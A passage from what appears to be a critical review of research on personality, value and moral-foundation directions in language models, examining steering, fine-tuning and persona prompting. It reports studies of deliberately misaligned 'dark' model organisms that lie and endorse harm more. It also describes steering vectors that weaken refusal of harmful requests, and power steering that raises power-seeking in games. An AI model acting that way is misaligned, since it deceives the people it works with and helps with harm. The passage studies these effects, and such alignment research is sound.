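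The separation also depends on how the researchers sorted the scenarios. They counted letting a colleague take the blame as deception, but letting a useful misunderstanding continue as exploitation, although in both cases the model benefits by not correcting a false belief. Steering raised the score on the misunderstanding item from 2.0 to 3.6. They also counted claiming credit for other people's work as grandiosity, though it is a kind of deception too. A fairer summary is that steering increased some forms of dishonesty and not others.

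To show that exploitation and deception have separate mechanisms, researchers would also need the reverse result, a feature that increases lying without increasing exploitation. Without it, the same mechanism might produce both, with deception requiring stronger steering.

### Do the feature labels make the result circular?

A language model wrote each feature's label after reading text on which the feature was active. Researchers learn little if they choose a feature because it is labelled "narcissistic" and then report that it makes a model sound narcissistic. Berg and Lulla chose their main features by activity rather than label, which avoids this problem. The labels affect only the interpretation, such as the claim that one feature represents manipulation.

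The researchers argue that the features chosen by label changed only what the model reported about itself. This is true of the scenarios, but those features raised endorsement of harm in the dilemmas about as much as the main features did.

The choice of settings is circular in a more serious way. Berg and Lulla tried different numbers of features and strengths, and picked the combination using the SD3 and the scenarios, two of the tests they then reported results on. They used the same settings for the features chosen by label, without searching for better settings, which favours the main features.

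In every steering condition, the system prompt told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should reply with one digit. The scenarios are therefore situational judgement items, which show what the steered model says it would do. The features also come from questionnaire answers, so they may partly represent how a ruthless character answers questionnaires.

### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

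In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) changed models by training instead of steering. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately misalign to study.

The researchers first had 318 people complete the SD3, the empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas, gambling tasks and a lying game. They then predicted each trait from the other measures, using a regression that drops weak predictors. On people left out of the fitting, the regression explained 54 per cent of the variance in psychopathy and 26 per cent in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9 per cent, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone.

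The paper presents a link between narcissism and self-serving lies as a human pattern that the models reproduce, but the link has a small coefficient (0.09) in a regression that failed to predict narcissism. The paper also calls affective dissonance, which includes pleasure at others' suffering, the central deficit connecting the three traits. In the network analysis meant to show this, affective dissonance ranked third, behind a lack of concern for others and psychopathy itself.

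For the second study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to give the most extreme ("dark") answers to questionnaires on Machiavellianism (36 items), narcissism (40) or psychopathy (64, or 44 for the OpenAI models because of the company's usage rules). They trained a fourth version of each model on all three questionnaires and four more on the opposite answers, for 56 models in total. Half of the dark answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the training didn't simply teach the models to agree.

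The table gives averages across the seven models. The trait scores come from the SD3, and the last two rows show the number of lies and honest answers out of three.

| Measure | Before training | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
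| Harm for little benefit | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Harm to prevent worse | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Self-serving lies | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Honesty that helps the other player | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

Training on a few dozen short answers was enough to change every measure. Training on the opposite answers lowered the dark trait scores.

However, the training seems to have produced one general "dark character" rather than three distinct personalities. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, and the Machiavellian models scored higher on psychopathy than the psychopathic models did. Overlap between the SD3's scales could contribute to this pattern.

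Some of the change may also come from a loss of ability. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models follow instructions poorly because they overfitted to the short training answers. A model that answered at random would, on average, tell 1.5 lies out of 3, give 1.5 honest answers, and endorse harm half the time. The results for lying, honesty and endorsing harm for little benefit all moved toward those values. Random answers can't explain why endorsement of harm to prevent something worse rose from 50 to about 70 per cent, or why the trait scores went well above 3.

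The paper describes the change as generalisation beyond the training items, because none of them appears in the SD3. But the SD3's designers drew on three of the same questionnaires, and the ideas overlap closely. One training item recommends never telling people your real reasons unless it is useful, which resembles the SD3 item about hiding things.

The same is true of the lying game. The training data contained no explicit instructions to deceive, according to Lulla and colleagues, but it did teach the Machiavellian models to reject "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. Lying more in a game is a small extension of those answers. A system prompt also told the models that they simulate personality profiles and should emulate the traits implied by earlier answers, so playing the character was part of the task.

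This training content could explain why fine-tuning increased lying but steering did not. The two studies also had only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, and the fine-tuned models' lying scores could partly reflect random answers. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence about whether deception has its own mechanism.

Lulla and colleagues conclude that dark personas exist inside the models and are easy to activate, but they analysed only the models' answers, not their activations. An obvious next step is to examine Berg and Lulla's three features after fine-tuning, since both studies used the same Llama model. If fine-tuning makes these features more active on ordinary prompts, and suppressing them reverses the change in behaviour, the two methods probably work through a common mechanism.

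### Do ordinary traits affect safety?

Prompts for ordinary Big Five traits can also change scores on safety tests. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, described each trait with a string of adjectives and told models to answer accordingly. Low conscientiousness had the largest effect, lowering safety scores by 20 to 40 percentage points. High extraversion reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1 and 9.4 in a Llama 3 model.

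Shared wording is also a problem here. The description of low conscientiousness includes "extremely irresponsible", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless". A model playing this character can be expected to get multiple-choice questions wrong, and its scores on general knowledge fell too. One of the tests measures knowledge useful for making weapons, and a lower score on it would normally count as safer.

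Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism reduced GPT-4.1's score on a test of everyday moral judgement by 26 points, but its general knowledge score by less than 3. Carelessness alone can't explain that difference. The model may still have been imitating how a bad person would answer the test, which differs from acting badly when someone asks for help.

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance with harmful requests. It tested 25 personas based on the Big Five, including versions of the Dark Triad, using both prompting and steering to produce each one. With prompting, the personas' safety rankings were similar across four models from three families, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Careless and callous personas tended to be among the least safe.

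The safety ranking of personas under prompting didn't predict their ranking under steering. In two of the models, the choice of persona made little difference under steering. In another, a prosocial persona that was among the safest when prompted was the least safe when steered. A safety test that uses only prompts or only steering could therefore miss a model's main weakness.

Li and colleagues partly attribute the reversal to some trait directions in that model pointing away from the direction associated with refusing requests. Steering along such a direction can weaken refusal regardless of what the trait means. Another possibility is that the texts used to derive a prosocial direction show people being helpful and dutiful, so the vector makes the model more obliging toward everyone. Under either explanation, a trait's name does not reliably indicate whether steering with its vector is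 safe.

Steering vectors for traits outside personality can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added vectors for sycophancy or hallucination during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, a method meant to stop the model from learning the unwanted trait. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark from 72 to 4 per cent, although a judge model still gave the model's answers an average hallucination score of 77 out of 100. The sycophancy vector had small effects that differed between benchmarks. Each result comes from a single run, but the changes for hallucination are very large. If a hallucination vector can affect refusal this much, a change in refusal after steering psychopathy isn't enough to show that psychopathy caused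 it.

### Can prosocial traits make a model safer?

If dark traits cause harmful behaviour, training a model toward the opposite traits should reduce it. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) appear to confirm this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3 8B to reject 66 statements describing disagreeable, careless or emotionally unstable people, such as "I insult people". During training, an algorithm pushed the model's activations toward agreement, and the model learned to disagree anyway. Its compliance with harmful requests fell almost to zero, although the training included no such requests.

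The control experiments suggest that agreeableness didn't cause the reduction in harm. Compliance also fell to a low level when the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with "I insult people". The same happened when they shuffled the answers or used traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. These versions lost much more general ability, so the choice of statements did matter for keeping the model useful.

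The main version may work partly because every training example has the same reply, "I do not agree with this statement", and learning to say this under pressure is similar to learning to refuse. After training, the model refused 66 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 53 per cent. Merzouk and colleagues propose comparing the direction their method learns with a refusal direction, which would test this explanation.

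### Cause or shared wording?

Steering and fine-tuning are interventions, so they caused the changes in the models' answers, but they may not have done so by changing a trait. If a trait did change, the effect should also appear on tests that share neither wording nor format with the trait items, and it should match what the trait means.

The existing results fit this poorly. Effects match the trait's meaning when the model reads a description of the trait, or when the test resembles the questionnaire used for training or for finding the features. Requests for harmful help share little wording with personality items, and steering can have large effects on how the model responds to them, but those effects don't reliably match the trait. No study has measured how much of the link between trait and effect comes from shared wording. Shared wording could account for most of it, as Kocielnik, Song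 and colleagues found when they removed surface features from their task-instruction vectors.

The same check would work for the dark features. Researchers could remove directions for hostile vocabulary, extreme ratings and agreement, then see whether steering still increases exploitation. They would need tasks in which the model acts, such as dividing money with a partner or reporting its own mistake. In any test of lying, they should first swap the payoffs and confirm that the unsteered model's answers change.

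## Do models have directions for human values and moral foundations?

Personality traits describe how people tend to behave, while values are the goals they consider important. The best-known theory of values predicts how similar or opposed every pair of values should be, so it allows a stricter test of how a model's directions are arranged than the Big Five does. Directions computed from contrasting texts partly match the theory's predictions, and steering with them changes the values a model expresses. As with the Big Five, there is much less evidence that researchers can steer one value without changing others.

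### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people hold across cultures. They form a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature, so one action often serves both. Power is control over people and resources, and pursuing it often means putting your own interests above other people's, which conflicts with both.

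The circle also has four broader regions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement.

A finer version of the theory divides the circle into 20 values. If they are evenly spaced, each step is 18 degrees, and the theory predicts the cosine similarity between any two directions:

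predicted cosine = cos(18° × number of steps between the values)

| Pair of values | Steps | Angle | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) and universalism (concern) | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
| Power (dominance) and universalism (concern) | 9 | 162° | −0.95 |
| Power (dominance) and benevolence (caring) | 10 | 180° | −1.00 |

When Blas and colleagues compared steering effects with the Big Two, they could predict only a sign for four pairs of traits. The circle can be used to predict a number for each of 190 pairs, but its even spacing is a simplification, and people's questionnaire answers fit it only approximately.

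### Do value directions form the circle?

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested these predictions with about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't. Most of the questions came from 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The researchers turned an argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting reason as the value-expressing answer. A language model wrote the other answer, for example by objecting to the cost or giving a counterexample. The main experiments used 200 pairs of answers per value.

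They compared two families of methods. Distribution-driven methods start from the activations that the two kinds of answer produce. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the mean difference between them to the model's activations. SAS computes a similar difference from sparse autoencoder features, SphericalSteer rotates activations toward the mean difference, and ODESteer moves them along a learned path. Behaviour-centric methods (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) look for a change in the activations that makes the value-expressing answer more likely.

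Before comparing the 20 vectors, the researchers subtracted their average from each one. This removes anything the vectors share, such as the difference between reasons written by people and replies written by a language model. They then measured the rank correlation between the 190 observed cosines and the predicted ones. The table shows this correlation for Qwen 3.5 9B, before and after instruction tuning, and for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often the base models chose the value-expressing answer when steered.

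| Method | Fit, Qwen base | Fit, Qwen tuned | Fit, Llama base | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
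| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The distribution-driven vectors clearly fit the circle better. The result held with new examples and with every question and answer paraphrased. But even the best fit, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, also exaggerate the certainty because their calculation assumes the 190 pairs are independent, although all come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the value labels, as Geng and colleagues did for personality traits, would give a more reliable test.

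Subtracting the average also makes it hard to say whether conflicting values point in opposite directions. Suppose there are only three vectors, all of equal length: benevolence and universalism, which have a cosine of 0.8, and power, which has a cosine of 0.5 with each. After centring, the cosine between power and benevolence is −0.71, although the original vectors had a positive cosine. The cosine between benevolence and universalism falls to zero. The fit to the circle therefore reflects relative similarity, and can't show that a model represents power as the opposite of benevolence.

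Some of the fit may come from how the arguments were labelled. The 9,324 arguments produced more than 25,000 items, so each argument had at least 2.7 value labels on average. If crowdworkers often gave the same argument labels for two neighbouring values, the vectors for those values would overlap because they came from the same text. In a test that favoured arguments with a single label, the fit for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. About half of the examples in that test still had several labels.

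Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that behaviour-centric vectors exploit shortcuts, since they change the model's choices without reflecting the structure of values. Random variation could produce the same pattern, because many different vectors may increase the same answer. If training finds one of them more or less by chance, the vectors for related values will look unrelated. Training two vectors for the same value would show whether this happens. The claim that the two families steer equally well holds only for Qwen. In Llama, the three methods that fit the circle best had more than twice the effect of any other.

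Larger models generally fit better. With CAA, the fit rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion version, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion version. However, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached only 0.38. Instruction tuning weakened the fit for every method in the one model where this comparison was made.

### Does steering one value move its neighbours?

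If the directions capture what the values mean, steering toward benevolence should also make the model favour universalism more and power less. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Some vectors raise every score and some scores are easy to raise, so they subtracted each vector's average effect and each score's average change.

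They then averaged the adjusted changes at each distance around the circle and scored how consistently these averages fell as the distance grew, with 1 meaning a perfectly consistent fall. Distribution-driven methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. Behaviour-centric methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

This is good evidence that steering helps nearby values more than distant ones, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that steering suppresses opposing values. If a benevolence vector raised universalism by 12 points and power by 4, and the average change was 8, the adjusted figures would be +4 and −4, even though the model had become more likely to favour power. If the same argument was used to create one value's vector and to test its neighbour, that could also explain part of the effect on nearby values.

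The fit to the circle predicted this pattern of side effects only slightly better than the size of the main effect did. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the correlation was 0.84 for the fit and 0.78 for the size of the main effect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger, at 0.18, with a second measure of the side effects based on the groups of values instead of distances.

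### A model's own values and prompted values

A model can express a value because it was told to or because its ordinary answer reflects that value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for these two cases, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B and two other small models. The researchers collected 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots. The models answered each question once without a system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation", followed by a definition.

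GPT-4o-mini sorted the model's ordinary answers and its prompted answers by whether they expressed a given value. For each of the ten values, the mean difference in activations between answers that did and didn't express it gave an intrinsic vector from the ordinary answers and a prompted vector from the prompted ones. The intrinsic vector may partly reflect the subject of the question, because a question about locks is more likely than a question about poetry to get an answer about security.

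The two vectors for the same value overlapped, so Han and colleagues also removed from each vector its projection onto the other to see what each contributed on its own. The table shows the average increase in the intended value when they steered Qwen in five languages using vectors made only from English text. The questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 6, and a judge model scored free-form answers to the same items from 0 to 10.

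| Steering vector | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector's advantage appears mainly on the questionnaire. Without their overlap, the prompted vector kept 73 per cent of its effect on the questionnaire and the intrinsic vector kept 27 per cent, but each kept about half of its effect in free-form answers. Questionnaires and model writing have given different impressions of a vector's effect in other cases too.

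The parts that the two vectors don't share also affect how the model writes. Intrinsic vectors produced more varied answers than prompted ones. When steered toward achievement, the model often used "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic vector, but "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, and steering along it made the models follow instructions more readily in general.

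Han and colleagues argue that the shared part carries the meaning of the values. They computed one shared direction per value and found that the first two principal components, which explained 72.5 per cent of the variance, grouped the values much as Schwartz's theory does. After rotating and rescaling this map to match the theory, they report an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broader groups. If the comparison used one point per group, that is not far above chance, because four random points rotated, reflected and rescaled to match a square reach about 0.5 on average. The match for the ten separate values is better evidence, because it was significantly closer than random baselines.

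The vectors also affected choices outside value questionnaires. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text-based adventure games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory describes the concerns behind people's moral judgements instead of their goals in life. It has five foundations:

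- **Care:** protecting people from harm.
- **Fairness:** sustaining cooperation and opposing cheating.
- **Loyalty:** standing by one's group.
- **Authority:** respecting legitimate hierarchy and tradition.
- **Sanctity:** avoiding degradation and impurity.

The theory groups care and fairness as individualising foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as binding foundations, which hold groups together. Unlike Schwartz's theory, it doesn't predict the angle between each pair of foundations. A revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve.

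In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from a set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, and used a language model to expand the set to about 200 per foundation. About 200 more scenarios described breaches of social convention that weren't moral violations. They computed each foundation's direction as the mean difference in activations between its scenarios and the social-convention ones.

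The researchers tested the directions on ordinary language by taking Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation and projecting each post's activations onto the matching direction. In base models, posts about a foundation scored higher than non-moral posts in only 56 to 61 per cent of random pairings, depending on the foundation, where guessing would give 50. These figures are medians across seven models, and they are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer with the clearest separation for each model and foundation, and ignored layers where the order was reversed.

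Yu and colleagues describe the match with human judgement as robust, but it looks weak from their figures. The test also compares moral posts with non-moral ones, so a direction for moral language in general could pass it. When they compared the foundations with one another, loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and sanctity was separate from the rest in 12. The last two results don't match the theory, which groups fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority.

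Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the revised theory and found that distribution-driven directions were more similar within the two groups than between them, though the average difference in cosine was only 0.04 to 0.10. This seems to conflict with the result above, but both studies may have found the same cluster of loyalty, authority and proportionality, which covers only part of what the theory predicts. Six of the seven within-group pairs are between binding foundations, which in this version include proportionality. If the cosines among those three foundations were about 0.23 above the rest, that alone would produce a difference of 0.10.

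Among the sparse autoencoder features closest to the care direction, one responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. But some features fit their labels poorly. Those labeled as authority include one for polite, expert-style answers and one for job titles containing "assistant", neither of which concerns respect for hierarchy. The researchers found no feature they could confidently assign to loyalty.

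Steering raised or lowered the model's score for the intended foundation on a moral questionnaire in nearly every case, and the effect was close to linear for 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The effect was often small. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the published slope implies a change of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale at the strongest setting. Steering with ten sparse features together had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. The scores cover only the foundation being steered, so a vector that made the model agree with every moral statement would look just as successful.

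A better test of specificity steered models along a direction from authority toward care and scored them on Schwartz's values, after adjusting for each model's average rating. The theories predict more universalism and benevolence, and less tradition and conformity. Eight of the 14 models showed every predicted change. The changes were again small. In the tuned Llama model, the combined score for universalism and benevolence rose by about 0.07 points at the strongest setting.

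Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the moral foundation directions. It made all five less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B but made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B. The weaker fit to Schwartz's circle seen in one Qwen model after tuning may therefore not occur in other model families.

### Prompting and steering on a Norwegian questionnaire

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tried to bring models closer to the moral views of a particular population. They compared six open models' answers to 30 questions with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Among the Norwegians, care and fairness correlated at 0.61 and the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between these two groups of foundations were at most 0.37.

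Only three models passed an attention check based on two control questions. The others gave similar answers whatever the question, which made their average scores look quite human. For the three that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured the distance between the model's five scores x and the human averages μ:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the human scores, so a difference counts for less if people often differ in that way.

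A short prompt telling the models to answer as an adult Norwegian on a survey panel cut the distance by 44 per cent in Gemma 4 E4B, 62 per cent in Qwen3 14B and 77 per cent in Qwen3 8B. The prompt contained no survey results, but it described the respondent's moral outlook as moderate. The unsteered models scored well above people on some foundations, so more moderate answers would bring them closer to the average even without any knowledge of Norway.

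With five scores, the average respondent in the sample has a squared distance (d²) of 5 from the Norwegian average. Gemma started at 3.65, so it was already closer to that average than a typical Norwegian is.

Activation steering worked poorly. The researchers made each vector from a single pair of sentences and added it at layer 15 with a strength of 5 in every model. In both Qwen3 models, a loyalty vector made the scores for all five foundations almost identical. In Gemma, it raised loyalty by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it raised authority (8.4 points) and purity, the questionnaire's name for sanctity (5.9 points), even more. Care and fairness fell by nearly 8 points each.

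The binding foundations moved together, as their correlations in humans would suggest. But reversing the vector also lowered care and fairness and slightly raised the binding foundations, so part of the effect was to flatten the profile overall. That flattening reduced Gemma's distance from the Norwegians from 5.42 to 1.87, so this distance is weak evidence of whether a model shares a population's moral views.

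The study is weak evidence about how prompting compares with steering in general. A vector built from one pair of sentences can't average out differences in wording, and the researchers chose the steering strength using a model that later failed the attention check. *Steering Geometry* used far more examples to build its vectors and tuned the strength for each method.

### Matching one person's values

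People differ in which values they put first, so a single setting can't suit everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to match advice to individuals. They took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which values conflict. For each dilemma, a language model rated the relevance r of 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying r by the importance u of the value to the user, relative to that person's average, gives a priority:

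priority = u × r

The system targets the two values with the highest priority. Suppose a dilemma about a promotion involves achievement (u = 1.2, r = 1), benevolence (u = 0.8, r = 0.5) and security (u = −0.5, r = 1). The priorities are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, so the system targets achievement and benevolence.

The researchers then tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by naming the target values in the prompt, adding the values' steering vectors, or using an adapter trained to prefer answers that express each value. The match in the table is the correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking a judge model found in the answer. Another judge scored how well the reasoning supported the advice, from 1 to 5.

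| Method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Prompt with target values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Steering vectors and target prompt | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| Adapters and target prompt | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Fine-tuning modestly outperformed steering on both measures, with or without the prompt. The prompt with a few relevant target values also worked better than the one with the full profile. The judge may exaggerate the loss of reasoning quality. People rated answers from the adapters and prompt 3.9 on average, but they didn't rate any steered answers.

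Poole and Jahanbakhsh found self-enhancement values the hardest to match and suggest that these values conflict with the model's prosocial defaults. A low starting score explains much of the difficulty. The two groups of users whom the unmodified model matched worst started at −0.04 and reached 0.41 and 0.48 with the best method. They gained more than the average user, whose score rose by 0.39, but still finished lower. Neuroticism showed a similar pattern in the Big Five experiments.

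The study provides little evidence about whether steering has unwanted effects on other values. In a separate test, 51 people rated the values in ordinary answers and in answers written with the target prompt. With the prompt, ratings of the target values rose by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, and ratings of the other values hardly changed. This is encouraging for prompting, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with steering vectors or adapters. Changes in the other values could also cancel out in the average, for example if a neighbouring value rose and a conflicting one fell.

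### Isolating one organisational value from the rest

*VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tackles side effects at the stage where the vectors are created. It covers 21 values that an organisation might want its AI systems to follow, such as confidentiality, innovation and accountability. Most workplace scenarios involve several of these at once. The obvious method, contrasting answers that follow all the relevant values with answers that violate them, gave almost the same vector for different values, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.94, because every vector mainly captured the difference between complying and not complying.

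The alternative method changes one value at a time. If a scenario involves innovation and confidentiality, one prompt tells the model to follow both values and the other mentions only confidentiality. A judge model keeps the pair for the innovation vector if only the first answer follows innovation and both answers follow at least half of the other relevant values. The vector is the mean difference between the first and second answers.

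This reduced the cosines to absolute values between 0.09 and 0.45. Some of the reduction may be noise, because the checks rejected most pairs, leaving only 384 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or about 18 per value. With so few pairs, random error in the vectors pushes their cosines toward zero. The second answer could also violate up to half of the other relevant values, so the contrast doesn't fully isolate the target value.

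The main experiment combined all the values into one vector and used it in every scenario. The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which the judge found that the model followed every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Value-isolating vector | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
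| Prompt listing the relevant values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Ordinary contrast vector and prompt | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Value-isolating vector and prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Adding the value-isolating vector to the prompt worked better than the prompt alone in all three models, most clearly in Phi. The vector alone beat the prompt alone only in Phi. Fine-tuning did better than the vector alone in Qwen and worse in the other two models. Fine-tuning can't be fairly compared with the last row, because the fine-tuned models didn't receive the list of values. This fine-tuning trained one adapter to imitate compliant answers, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a separate adapter for each value on pairs of better and worse answers.

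A vector that combines every value can improve compliance without controlling any single value. Mittal and colleagues also built a separate vector for each scenario from only the relevant values. It did worse than the equivalent all-purpose vector in Qwen and Phi, and better only in Mistral. They acknowledge that reducing the overlap between the value vectors didn't let them control each value independently. Bhandari and colleagues found the same for the Big Five. The best combination of vector and prompt raised overall compliance but lowered compliance with a few values, including reliability in Mistral and Phi.

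## How does post-training move the assistant along personality directions?

Unsteered chat models tend to score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause. To check this, researchers can take one trait direction v and compare the model's average activation along it before and after post-training:

shift = (h_after − h_before)·v

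The measured shift along a personality direction depends on which text the model processes before and after post-training. Suppose activations on the model's own replies project to 0.4 on average before post-training and 1.1 after it, a shift of 0.7. If both versions then read the same replies and their projections differ by only 0.1, most of the shift comes from changes in what the model writes rather than in how it represents the same text.

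Training may also change the direction itself, so a vector extracted from one version of the model may represent something slightly different in the other. A base model, which has had no post-training, also has no default speaker to measure, because it continues whatever text it gets. For example, it could continue "I would describe myself as" as a cover letter or as a dating profile.

To measure a base model's personality, researchers have to supply a speaker or a question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a character called Alex and asks what Alex would do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives base models 8,000 multiple-choice questions about the Big Five and the Dark Triad, in six formats, and takes the most probable answer letter. The scores describe Alex or the most probable answer to a question, and may not match how the base model writes elsewhere.

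### Do trait directions survive post-training?

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through the training of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers published intermediate versions. The researchers could extract usable vectors after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour took much longer to emerge. Vectors from the base model still steered the finished assistant.

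Vectors from pretraining still steer the assistant, which shows that post-training doesn't erase the directions, though it may change them. Even the earliest vectors transferred, although their cosine with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Evidently a vector can steer a model well even when it isn't closely aligned with the model's current trait direction.

Different stages of post-training affected different traits. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, made it harder to steer toward impoliteness but not toward the other three traits. Steering toward evil and sycophancy became less effective only after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. These results measure how much a vector raises a trait above its unsteered level, so they don't show how far post-training moved that level.

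### Mapping the characters a model can play

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, compares the default assistant with the characters the same model can play. It covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has five steps:

1. A language model lists 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and writes five system prompts for each.
2. The target model answers 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 replies per role.
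3. A judge model decides whether each reply is fully in character, partly in character (the model still identifies itself as an AI) or not in character.
4. The researchers average the middle-layer activations over the reply tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They keep averages that come from at least ten replies.
5. They subtract the overall average and run a principal component analysis on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors.

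The first component was similar in all three models. Correlations between the models' role loadings on it exceeded 0.92.

| Model | Components needed for 70% of the variance | Roles at one end of the first component | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
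| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

The researchers then located the default assistant using its replies to the same questions with no role assigned. It was extreme on the first component but fairly ordinary on the next nine. On a scale where each component's two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

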